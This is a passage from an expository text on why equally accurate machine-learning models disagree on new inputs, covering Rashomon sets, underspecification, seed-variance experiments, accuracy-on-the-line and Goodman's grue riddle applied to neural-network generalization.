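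Procedural causes are choices people make when training the models, such as stopping training early or choosing a model class that excludes the best solution. The four linear classifiers on the square are tied because of the second kind of choice. Adding more points at the same corners would not break the tie, but a class that allowed two lines would contain a model that gets every corner right.

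### Can the disagreement be removed?

If two models give very different probabilities for the same group of cases, at least one must be wrong about that group, and labeled examples can show which. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) builds a method on this argument. The method finds the pair of models that differ most on a validation set, selects the cases where one gives a clearly higher probability than the other, and uses the labels to find which model does worse there. It moves that model's probabilities toward the labels and toward the average of all the models, and keeps the change only if the model's error on those cases falls. It then makes the same change to test cases where the pair differs in the same direction, and moves on to other pairs.

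Haghighat and colleagues tested reconciliation on four datasets, each with 25 models of several types, including small neural networks. They counted two models as disagreeing on a case if their probabilities differed by more than five percentage points. Reconciliation cut the average disagreement rate by 90.5% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed by −0.73% to +2.58% relative to averaging the original models. Much of the disagreement on familiar data can therefore be removed with little or no loss of accuracy. But reconciliation edits the models, so its success does not make the original models equivalent. It also needs labels for cases like those in dispute, and such labels are usually missing for new kinds of input.

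Singh and Castillo settle conflicts more simply, by giving each person the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns. On the 2019 releases, this policy wrongly flagged 28% of the people who did not reoffend, compared with 43% for the original scoring systems. But it missed 31% of the people who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the original systems.

### When models share their errors

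Neither method can correct an error that all the models share, because such an error causes no disagreement. Shared errors can do more harm than scattered ones. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. The chance that all ten reject the same creditworthy applicant is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all use the same model. Jain and colleagues call this pattern of repeated rejection *outcome homogenization*. In a healthcare case study, they sampled Rashomon sets by several methods and used the models to decide which patients should get scarce places in a program. The pattern persisted even though the models differed. One reason they give is that biases in the available data can make every good model rate some qualified people as poor candidates.

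Ganesh and colleagues trace similar behavior in models from different developers to choices made by convention, such as adopting a popular design without checking that it suits the task. Language models can share errors for the same reason, and because developers fine-tune many models from one pretrained network. A common cause is easier to detect with questions that have several options than with yes-or-no questions. If two language models each pick a wrong option at random on a four-option question, they will pick the same one a third of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that they learned the same mistake, or that one wrong option is especially tempting.

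## Equally accurate models that diverge on new kinds of input

The error rates of two models limit how often they can disagree, but only on the distribution used to measure those errors. On other distributions, models with the same test score may disagree on most inputs or on very few, and experiments have found both.

### Underspecification

A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns training data into a finished model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline *underspecified* if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. These models belong to a Rashomon set, but they may behave differently away from the training distribution. If they do, a pipeline that selects only for held-out accuracy will return an arbitrary one of them.

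D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the training data don't match the eventual use. For example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had used to mark lesions they thought were cancerous. A doctor's judgment may draw on information that the photograph lacks, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink. Retraining with another seed would produce the same defect. In an underspecified pipeline, a model with the desired behavior would score just as well on the held-out test as one without it, and the seed may determine which one training produces. The bracket networks are an example, since equal count and nested both score 100%.

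The difference affects the remedy. Removing the ink from the photographs would probably lower the test score, but adding a requirement that selects the better of two equally accurate models need not reduce accuracy.

Epidemic models can fit the same early case counts and still predict very different peaks. The standard model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both for β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days and for β = 0.7 per day and D = 2 days. But the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data, the predicted peak depended on the value of D at which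 the fitting started, and equally good fits could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

### Stress tests on models that differ only in seed

A *stress test* uses inputs chosen to check behavior that the ordinary test doesn't cover. It may compare accuracy across subgroups, use data from a shifted distribution, or change one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes.

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrain one pipeline several times, usually changing only the seed. They confirm that the models have nearly the same held-out accuracy, then run them all on a stress test. If every model does equally badly, the cause may be structural, or the test may be hard. If the scores differ, they check whether the differences are large, whether they exceed sampling noise, and whether held-out accuracy predicts them. If it does, the models were not equally good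 in the first place. A few dozen seeds can reveal underspecification but, like any sample from a Rashomon set, cannot rule it out.

The table gives some of their results, with standard deviations after the ± signs.

| Models | Held-out test | Stress test | Result on stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 image networks | 75.9% ± 0.1 correct | pixelated images | 19.7% ± 2.4 correct |
| 30 BiT image networks | 86.2% ± 0.1 correct | altered contrast | 46.2% ± 1.9 correct |
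| 100 BERT models rating sentence similarity | correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs | correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 100 BERT models resolving pronouns | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | reliance on gender stereotypes about jobs | correlation from 0.26 to 0.51 |

The ResNet-50 networks were trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The BiT networks started from a single network already trained on a much larger collection. In both groups, the spread in accuracy was more than ten times as large on some kinds of damaged image as on clean images, and accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict accuracy on damaged ones. The spread depended on the kind of damage. On brightened images, the ResNet-50 accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points.

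Networks with similar accuracy can also disagree on many inputs. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, the 50 ResNet-50 networks were all close to 25.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Yet replacing one of them with another would change the answer for 50.9% of the photographs on average, compared with 16.0% on ImageNet. For BiT, this disagreement rate rose from 6.4% on ImageNet to 25.3% on ObjectNet. Most of the increase goes with the drop in accuracy. The ratio of disagreement rate to error rate was 0.66 on ImageNet and 0.69 on ObjectNet for ResNet-50, and 0.46 and 0.53 for BiT. The networks made many more errors on ObjectNet, and they shared these errors about as often as on ImageNet, or slightly less often.

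### Medical images and records

The medical evidence is more limited. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from training. Performance varied more from seed to seed on the new camera than on the standard test set (p = 0.007), although only 287 images came from that camera. They also measured how well the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. Two of the networks were almost identical on this measure for the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the fifth.

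A second experiment compared ten skin-condition networks across skin types. The variation between seeds looked larger than sampling noise for only one type (p = 0.03). The paper reports this test for four types and calls the result exploratory. With four tests, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 11% even if no real effect existed.

D'Amour and colleagues tested 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Two models that differed only in random seed reacted to different degrees, and the decisions that changed in one were mostly for different patients or times than those that changed in the other. A model trained without time stamps did just as well on the held-out test, so relying on time of day was unnecessary, as one would expect from underspecification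 but not from a structural failure.

### One hundred BERT models

The gender tests in the table measure how closely a model's answers follow the actual share of women in each occupation. For example, a model may rate "a doctor is walking" as closer in meaning to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". This tendency had little relation to accuracy on the main task, so a model could do well without relying on stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues produced the 100 models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained BERT models 20 times each. On the pronoun task, models from the same pretraining run tended to rely on stereotypes to a similar degree. A fine-tuned version of a published model may therefore have tendencies that another pretraining seed would not have produced.

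In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of one pretrained BERT model to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. On 9,815 held-out sentence pairs, all 100 had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of pairs on average. All the copies were right on the same 6,526 pairs and wrong on the same 526.

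McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that checks whether a model relies on syntax or on word overlap. A model can do well on ordinary pairs by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, because "the judge thanked the pilot" does not imply "the pilot thanked the judge". The copies' accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, averaging 19%. When a phrase such as "behind the manager" separated the subject from its verb, their accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

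McCoy and colleagues merged "contradicts" and "neither" into a single answer, "does not imply", which is the right answer for every swapped pair. A copy's accuracy on these pairs is therefore the share for which it gives that answer. The worst copy gave it for none of them and the best for 66.2%, so they disagreed on 66.2% of the swapped pairs. On familiar pairs, two copies disagreed on about 7%.

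Some generalizations varied with the seed, but others, including wrong ones, did not. On passive sentences no copy was more than 4% correct, so all 100 made much the same mistake. No copy was reliably correct on the swaps either, where guessing would have given 50%. McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the many low points of the loss, since weak inductive biases do not favor one over another. They suggest stronger biases, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

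### Seeds and certified robustness

The BERT models in these experiments had at most 340 million parameters, and each was fine-tuned for one task. The spread in their results is therefore a poor guide to how much today's far larger language models vary with the random seed. But recent work on small image networks shows that models with nearly equal accuracy can still differ greatly on new kinds of input.

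In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) studied inputs very close to the test images. A network is *certifiably robust* at an image if a program can prove that changing each pixel by up to ε would not alter the network's top answer. If two networks give the same top answer for an image and the program certifies both there, they provably agree on all such variations of the image, which is a limited form of equivalence.

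Le and Cao trained ten networks with different seeds to recognize handwritten digits, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. With ε = 0.007, the program certified 54.3% of 100 test images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. The design explains part of this contrast, because stopping at a fixed accuracy keeps accuracies close together and certification rates vary most at values of ε where about half the images pass. The program also had only five minutes per image, so a missing certificate does not prove that an altered answer exists. However, networks with more certified images in one half of the sample also tended to have more in the other (a correlation of at least 0.966), so the differences between networks were not due to the choice of images.

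The second dataset, images of the surface of Mars with or without frost, gives weaker evidence. For five of the six values of ε, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, but sampling noise alone could produce a spread of about five points with 100 images. The correlation between the two halves fell as low as 0.311.

### A degree of underspecification

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define underspecification as a quantity. Let H be a class of models, such as all possible weight settings for one design. Let H′ be the largest subset of H whose members all have a low error on the training data and on the held-out data, and in which any two members give different predictions on almost every out-of-distribution input. The *degree of underspecification* is

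vol(H′) / vol(H),

which is the share of the class that this subset takes up.

Read literally, the last condition is too strict for the yes-or-no tasks for which Teney and colleagues state it. With only two possible answers, at least two of any three models must agree on each input, so three models cannot all differ from one another almost everywhere. In practice, Teney and colleagues treat the number of sufficiently different models they can train as a sign of the degree. They train several networks at once and penalize them for responding to the same features. The penalty pushes the networks' input gradients, which record how much the output changes when each input number changes slightly, toward right angles with one another. A second penalty keeps the gradients in directions in which natural images vary, because otherwise the networks could differ only on pixel patterns that no photograph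 contains. In one case, three networks answered most questions about pictures identically while relying on different parts of the picture.

A volume also counts every weight setting equally, although training reaches some far more often than others, so a pipeline could have a high degree of underspecification and still return much the same model every time. Seed experiments instead measure the models that training produces.

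Teney and colleagues, like Freiesleben and Zezulka, conclude that held-out accuracy can guide the choice of a model for out-of-distribution use only under further assumptions. In many experiments, however, it has worked well for this purpose.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on shifted test sets against their accuracy on the ordinary ones. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. The models ranged from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks, and longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not away from it. One comparison used 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a later set built in the same way. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation (R² = 0.997).

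The line appears when both accuracies are transformed with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. It usually lies below the diagonal. On CIFAR-10.1, another re-creation of the same test set, the fitted line predicts about 88% accuracy for a model that scores 95% on the original test set, and about 69% for one that scores 80%. All models lose accuracy, but the more accurate of two models usually remains more accurate.

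Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. Each input is a list x of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. The inputs with label y are scattered around the point yμ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each number. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x, and is right with probability

acc = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

Now let the shift replace μ by αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ by γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

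Φ⁻¹(acc_new) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_old) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ/‖θ‖).

The last term depends on how closely the weights align with Δ. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The remaining terms give a straight line with the same slope, α/γ, for every classifier.

The argument fails if the shift favors some classifiers over others. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Two classifiers that each use one of these features are both right 84% of the time. Adding noise of standard deviation 1 to both features lowers the first classifier's accuracy to 76% and the second's to 54%. If the noise added to each feature instead had the same standard deviation as that feature, both would drop to 76%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in CIFAR-10 photographs.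 When they added equal, independent noise to every pixel, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation, but when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs, it accounted for 93%.

These lines are compatible with the results on seeds. Miller and colleagues compare models that range from poor to excellent, so a scatter of one or two points hardly shows. The models in the seed experiments have nearly the same held-out accuracy, so almost all of the variation in their accuracy on new kinds of input is scatter around the line.

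### Agreement on the line

A linear relationship between models' accuracy on familiar inputs and on new kinds of input does not show how often two models give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore plotted the agreement between pairs of models in the same way. Where accuracy followed a line, so did agreement. The two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept for neural networks, but not for other kinds of model.

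This regularity makes disagreement predictable, but not small. For CIFAR-10.1, the fitted line predicts that two networks that agree on 95% of familiar images will agree on about 89% of the new ones, so their disagreement rate would more than double, from 5% to about 11%.

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an engineer with unlabeled images of the new kind can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate accuracy. On eight shifts where the line held, Baek and colleagues' estimates had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. On two shifts where it did not hold, their estimates were off by about five points, and most of the other methods they tried did worse. Agreement points that do not form a line are a warning that held-out accuracy may not rank the models correctly. Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal.

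### Where the line hides differences or breaks

Overall accuracy can rise along a line while accuracy on a subgroup falls. Suppose 80% of the images in a shifted test set show animals in their usual surroundings and 20% show them elsewhere. Four models score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on the first group, but 60%, 50%, 40% and 30% on the second. Their overall scores are 60%, 66%, 72% and 78%. The fourth model has the highest overall score but is the worst choice for someone whose images mostly show animals in unusual surroundings.

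Average accuracy can hide a failure of this kind even on familiar data. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, studied Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. After standard training, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 57.3%. Kumar attributes this to the network classifying typical pictures by a shared rule and fitting the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers for the exceptions fragile. A fixed perturbation to the inputs changed those answers far more often than the others. Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions and rebalance the training data, which raised accuracy on the worst combination to 80.8%.

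*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting out-of-distribution accuracy without labels. It found that current methods fail when subgroups in the data arise from a strong spurious correlation, such as between bird and background. When the subgroups were simply different categories of object, a method based on agreement ranked performance fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92.

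Out-of-distribution accuracy can even fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to cause this. Shortcut features can contribute, because they tend to overshadow the more complex features that matter and so leave a larger set of nuisance features. For linear classifiers, the paper proves a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error and identifies the conditions on the noise and the nuisance features that make it large.

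The next table lists kinds of shift by how well a line fits the accuracies. The last figure comes from Baek and colleagues, and the rest come from Miller and colleagues.

| Change in the inputs | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|
| New photographs collected by the original procedure | 0.995 to 0.997 |
| The same classes of object from another collection | 0.991 to 0.995 |
| Simulated fog | 0.990 |
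| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| Independent noise in every pixel | 0.44 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.263 |

The fit was weak for the tissue slides. Among models that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. Averaging each design's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation, so the random seed cannot be the only cause.

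Broadly, the line holds when a shift makes the task harder for all models in much the same way, and breaks when the shift affects a feature that some models rely on more than others. It is easier to recognize afterward which has happened than to predict it. Fog and pixel noise are both artificial changes to the same photographs, but fog leaves the line almost intact while pixel noise breaks it. The agreement check can distinguish such cases, but it requires inputs of the new kind.

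## Goodman's riddle of induction and what a network generalizes

Networks with the same test score can give different outputs on new inputs because their training examples fit more than one rule. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general form of this problem in the 1940s and 1950s, using an example about emeralds. His chapter *The New Riddle of Induction* starts from David Hume's point that a prediction about an unobserved case is neither a report of experience nor a logical consequence of it. Hume had asked what justifies such predictions, whereas Goodman asked why people extend some observed patterns to new cases but not others that fit the observations equally well. Scorzato (2025) writes in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* that no answer has been widely accepted in the 70 years since.

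### Green and grue

Goodman's definition of *grue* uses a future time t, such as the start of 2036. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, give it in this form: an object is grue if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. *Bleen* is the same with the colors exchanged. A grue object doesn't have to change color. For example, a blue emerald first examined in 2040 has been grue all along.

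The argument then runs as follows.

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green.
2. Since t is still in the future, all these emeralds are also grue, by definition.
3. Every instance of a generalization supports it.
4. So the examined emeralds support "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green".
5. Of an emerald that nobody examines before t, the grue generalization implies that it is blue, and the green one that it is green.
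6. So the same evidence supports two contradictory predictions equally well.

The grue example shows that the third premise is false, although the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* call it a natural first step toward a logic of induction. The premise would let the evidence support anything, since "blue" in the definition of grue could be replaced with "red" or "made of glass".

Goodman also gave a more ordinary example: finding another piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to expect that the next man is. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones. The riddle is to explain what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not.

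### The charge that grue is artificial

An obvious complaint is that the definition of grue mentions a time and green needs no such thing. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with:

- grue = green if examined before t, otherwise blue
- green = grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen

Someone who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to explain "green".

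The philosopher Richard Swinburne answered that one can see whether a thing is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue. He called predicates like "green" qualitative and proposed that they take priority. Thorn and Schurz object that this excludes too much and too little. "Born in France" isn't qualitative, because it refers to a particular place, yet a pollster can reasonably project it from a random sample. Some qualitative predicates, meanwhile, are unreasonable to project. One can describe each sampled object in such detail that nothing else fits the description, join the descriptions with "or", and add "or is blue". Every object in the sample satisfies this predicate, and projecting it implies that almost everything else is blue. The predicate works like a network that has memorized its training examples and gives an arbitrary answer to everything else.

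Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is better entrenched and we prefer it when the two conflict. This explains our preference by the history of our language, and a different history might have entrenched other words. W. V. Quine suggested that this history was no accident, because natural selection had shaped our sense of which things are alike. Ancestors who grouped things usefully were more likely to survive.

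### Two riddles about one network

For neural networks, the riddle takes two forms. Several rules fit the training data, and the *learner's riddle* is which of them the network applies to new inputs. The *observer's riddle* is which hypothesis about the trained network our tests support. In the bracket example, the learner's riddle concerns the four strings that never occur in training. The observer sees only a perfect score on the other 12 and must decide whether it supports "this network computes equal count" or "this network computes nested".

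The learner's riddle has a factual answer for each trained network, because the finished weights determine an output for every string. An observer can discover part of that answer by running the network on `())(`. But testing never excludes every rival hypothesis on a large domain, since an added unit can change a network's output beyond any finite set of tests. (Saul Kripke's "quus", a rule that matches addition only for small numbers, poses a related problem about which rule someone follows.)

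An observer may also have evidence from outside the training data, such as the weights or the behavior of other networks from the same pipeline. But observers risk treating their own sense of what is natural as evidence about the network. A person who thinks the nested rule is the obvious one for brackets has not yet learned anything about which rule training produced.

### Rivals that are both natural

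Goodman's riddle arises for a learner whenever two rules fit the data and differ elsewhere. Neither rule has to be strange, so the riddle remains even if training never finds functions like grue. Nobody expects ordinary training on photographs to produce a network that swaps "cat" and "dog" after 2036, for example, and a network that receives no date couldn't do so.

The two bracket rules, "nested" and "equal count", are related in the same way as green and grue. Each rule can be defined as the other with the answer reversed on the strings missing from training, yet both are natural. Word overlap and syntax were a practical example of such a pair for the BERT models that judged sentences.

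### Simplicity and the choice of language

People usually choose the simpler of two rules that fit the data, but which rule is simpler to state depends on the language. A speaker of the grue language can state the grue hypothesis in fewer words than the green one. Scorzato extends this argument to any theory. Let Ξ be a quantity that is zero exactly when all the theory's assumptions hold. The whole theory can then be written as Ξ = 0, and no theory could be shorter.

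Scorzato avoids the problem by requiring that a theory's basic quantities be directly measurable, with results that form one unbroken range, such as 5 ± 0.1. Nothing guarantees that Ξ meets this requirement. Grue also conflicts with it near t. If the clock may be off by a minute, someone who examines a green emerald at t can't tell whether it is grue or bleen, and these are two separate possibilities instead of one range. Scorzato then measures a theory's complexity by its shortest formulation in measurable terms. He aims to describe how scientists choose theories, not to show that the chosen theories are likely to be true, so his criterion doesn't predict which solution gradient descent will reach.

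The way a network's inputs and weights represent functions plays the role that language plays in Goodman's riddle. With inputs of +1 and −1, a network with one middle layer needs two middle units to compute either equal count or nested on strings of four brackets. (The three-unit network for nested in the first section was not the smallest possible.) Suppose a program first pairs off the brackets and gives the network an extra input, U, the number of unpaired brackets. Nested then needs no middle units, because 1 − U is positive exactly when every bracket is paired, but equal count still needs some. A preference for small networks therefore favors neither rule with the original inputs, but favors nested when U is added.

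Complexity theory limits how much the choice of language can matter. Write K₁(h) for the length of the shortest description of a hypothesis h in one language and K₂(h) for its length in another. If each language can define the other's basic words, there is a constant c such that, for every h,

|K₁(h) − K₂(h)| ≤ c.

This is because a description can begin with the definitions and use the new words from then on. For green and grue, the definitions take a few lines. A hypothesis that fills a thousand pages in one language therefore can't fit on one page in the other, and vocabulary matters less as hypotheses get longer. (The bound fails if one language can express things that the other cannot.) The bound is a good reason to call a table of billions of bracket strings complicated in any reasonable language. It doesn't help us choose between green and grue, whose descriptions differ by less than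 c, or between the two bracket rules, each of which fits in a line or two of code.

### No free lunch, and inductive bias

The *no-free-lunch theorems* show that a learner cannot avoid the riddle by having no preferences and just following the data. In the best-known version, from David Wolpert in 1996, every learner does equally well on unseen inputs when averaged over all possible target functions. For any given missing string, eight of the 16 functions that fit the 12 bracket strings make it true. Whatever a learner answers for the four missing strings, it gets two right on average, so equal count, nested and a coin toss do equally well.

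Sterkenburg objects in *Values in Machine Learning* that Wolpert's average begs the question. Counting all 16 functions as equally likely assumes that the known answers carry no information about the missing ones, which would make learning impossible. But he notes that other versions of the result, which don't need this assumption, show that for every learning algorithm there is some distribution of examples on which it probably does badly. An algorithm can therefore generalize well only in situations that suit its built-in assumptions, which machine learning researchers call its *inductive bias*.

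Inductive bias is a network's nearest counterpart to entrenchment. Its sources include the network's design, the training algorithm and whatever the network retains from earlier tasks. Pretraining is the source most like entrenchment, because it is a record of past projection that can still affect the network after fine-tuning, as it affected the BERT models' reliance on stereotypes.

The parallel is limited because Goodman offered entrenchment as a test of which projections are legitimate, whereas inductive bias only describes which ones a learner makes. Engineers can choose a bias because they believe it suits the task, and Sterkenburg counts this as a sound reason to prefer one design. But saying that a network extended a rule because its bias favored that rule explains nothing unless someone can identify the bias independently. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle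 of Induction*, points out that Goodman's term "projectible" has the same weakness, because it labels the solution but doesn't say what it is.

### When the sample is random

Thorn and Schurz describe ideal conditions for induction and ask which predicates can be projected reliably under them, rather than trying to list the good predicates. The first condition is that the sample is random, so that every group of n objects has the same chance of selection. The second, which they call *domain stability*, is that sampling does not alter the objects, apart from the trivial fact that they are now in the sample.

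Suppose there are 1,000 emeralds, all green, and someone examines a random 100 of them before t and no others. The 100 examined emeralds are grue, and the other 900 are not. If the examiner had drawn a different 100, those would have been the grue ones, because whether a green emerald is grue depends on whether it is examined, while its being green does not. Projecting "green" from the sample to the rest therefore succeeds whichever 100 are examined, and projecting "grue" fails.

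This is one of the better answers to Goodman's original case, and it needs no list of natural properties, although Thorn and Schurz find that natural properties help when the sample is small. It also explains why a held-out test set is informative about its own distribution, since random splitting meets the first condition. But it doesn't decide between the bracket rules. Whether `())(` is nested doesn't depend on whether it was in the training data, so both rules satisfy domain stability. Random sampling fails because training had no chance of drawing that string, and out-of-distribution inputs by definition depart from the ideal conditions.

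### Features that people do not see

Quine's answer to Goodman relied on a sense of similarity that evolution gave people. Networks don't have that history, and Buckner argues that they may project features that people would never consider. His evidence comes from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered to make a network give a wrong answer. In the best-known case, a change too small for people to notice led a network to label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence.

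The same altered image often fools networks with different designs and training sets, and even gets the same wrong label from them. Researchers' first assumption, that such errors came from quirks each network had picked up from noise in its training data, didn't explain this. Buckner relies mainly on a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that networks trained only on adversarial images also did well on ordinary photographs. When the team removed the features responsible for the errors from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. The features therefore carry information about what is in a picture, though people can't see them.

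Buckner concludes that evolution gives us a practical reason to trust our own sense of similarity but doesn't rule out other projectible features. He speculates that such features might explain some of the success of networks at problems such as protein folding, where human intuition is poor. Quine himself expected mature sciences to outgrow our innate sense of similarity.

Buckner also warns that a useful feature may be an *artifact*, a product of how a system processes its inputs. For example, a lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light source is, but there was no flare in the scene. He suggests checking whether very different learning methods find the same feature, and whether acting on the feature changes anything else in the world.

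The evidence on ordinary photographs leaves Goodman's question partly open. It shows that these features support predictions about new photographs like the old ones, but an artifact could do that too and then fail on photographs from another camera. If a network uses features that people have no words for, its actual rule may be missing from every list of hypotheses that observers draw up. This may not always be so, since Buckner also cites experiments in which people guessed, at rates well above chance, which labels networks would give to images that looked like nonsense.

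### Measuring what a model projects

One way to study a learner's inductive bias is to give it a little data and see how it fills in the rest. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test, the *inductive bias probe*, for models already trained on one task that can adapt to others. The probe starts from a *world model*, a proposal about which facts, called the state, determine the right answers. In the board game Othello, for example, the state is the position on the board, which many sequences of moves can produce.

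Vafa and colleagues invent a small task in which the answer depends only on the state, such as a random 0 or 1 for each board position. They fine-tune the model on 100 examples and record its answers for new inputs. They then start again from the original model with a new task, 100 times in all. A single task has no correct extrapolation, because many functions of the state fit 100 examples. But over many tasks, a model that relies on the state should give the same answer to two inputs with the same state, and should often give different answers to inputs with different states. If m(x) is the fine-tuned model's answer and φ(x) is the state, the two scores are

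respect = P( m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinction = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ),

which they rescale so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, since a model that always gives the same answer would have perfect respect and no distinction. For continuous quantities, the probe compares the model with an "oracle" that receives the true state.

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, until it could predict planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it on simple functions of the Newtonian state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

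They also fine-tuned it on 1% of the true values to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, and the predictions were poor. For a larger set of simulated systems, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the predicted strength of the force. Newton's law makes it proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law all five times.

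### How much the probe shows

Vafa and colleagues take the five formulas as evidence that the transformer behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The evidence is weak, because all five samples were random draws from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If that function is irregular, short formulas fitted to different samples of it will differ.

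Another doubt is that the force on a light planet can't be worked out from its path alone, even with Newton's laws, because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which hardly affects the path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network two true force values from each test system. They also repeated the work with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the formula was still wrong. The failure on our own solar system is the most convincing part of the result, because in that test they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses. A network can predict orbits almost perfectly and still fail to extend a few force values according to Newton's law.

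In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 were given the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented. Most of their predictions were poor too, but all three models are now out of date, and the test was not the full probe.

The Othello results show that the scores are hard to interpret. The table compares networks first trained to predict moves with networks that started from random weights. Vafa and colleagues use the ratio, respect divided by (1 − distinction), as a summary. The last column gives accuracy on a new task, judging whether black has more pieces along the edges.

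| Network | Respect | Distinction | Ratio | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, random start | 0.228 | 0.990 | 23 | 81.6% |
| Recurrent network, pretrained | 0.632 | 0.797 | 3.1 | 96.4% |
| Transformer, random start | 0.708 | 0.843 | 4.5 | 96.7% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.703 | 0.624 | 1.9 | 99.6% |

Vafa and colleagues say that models with better scores adapt better to new tasks. They report only the absolute values of the correlations between the ratio and accuracy, which are 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on three tasks. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes but negative signs, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. The randomly initialized recurrent network has a large influence on this result. The correlations are still negative among the five pretrained networks alone, though five points are too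 few to establish much. The scores also change with the amount of fine-tuning data, so the probe measures a network together with a fine-tuning procedure. The pretrained transformer's distinction score rose from 0.363 with ten examples to 0.853 with 500, while its respect score fell from 0.862 to 0.578.

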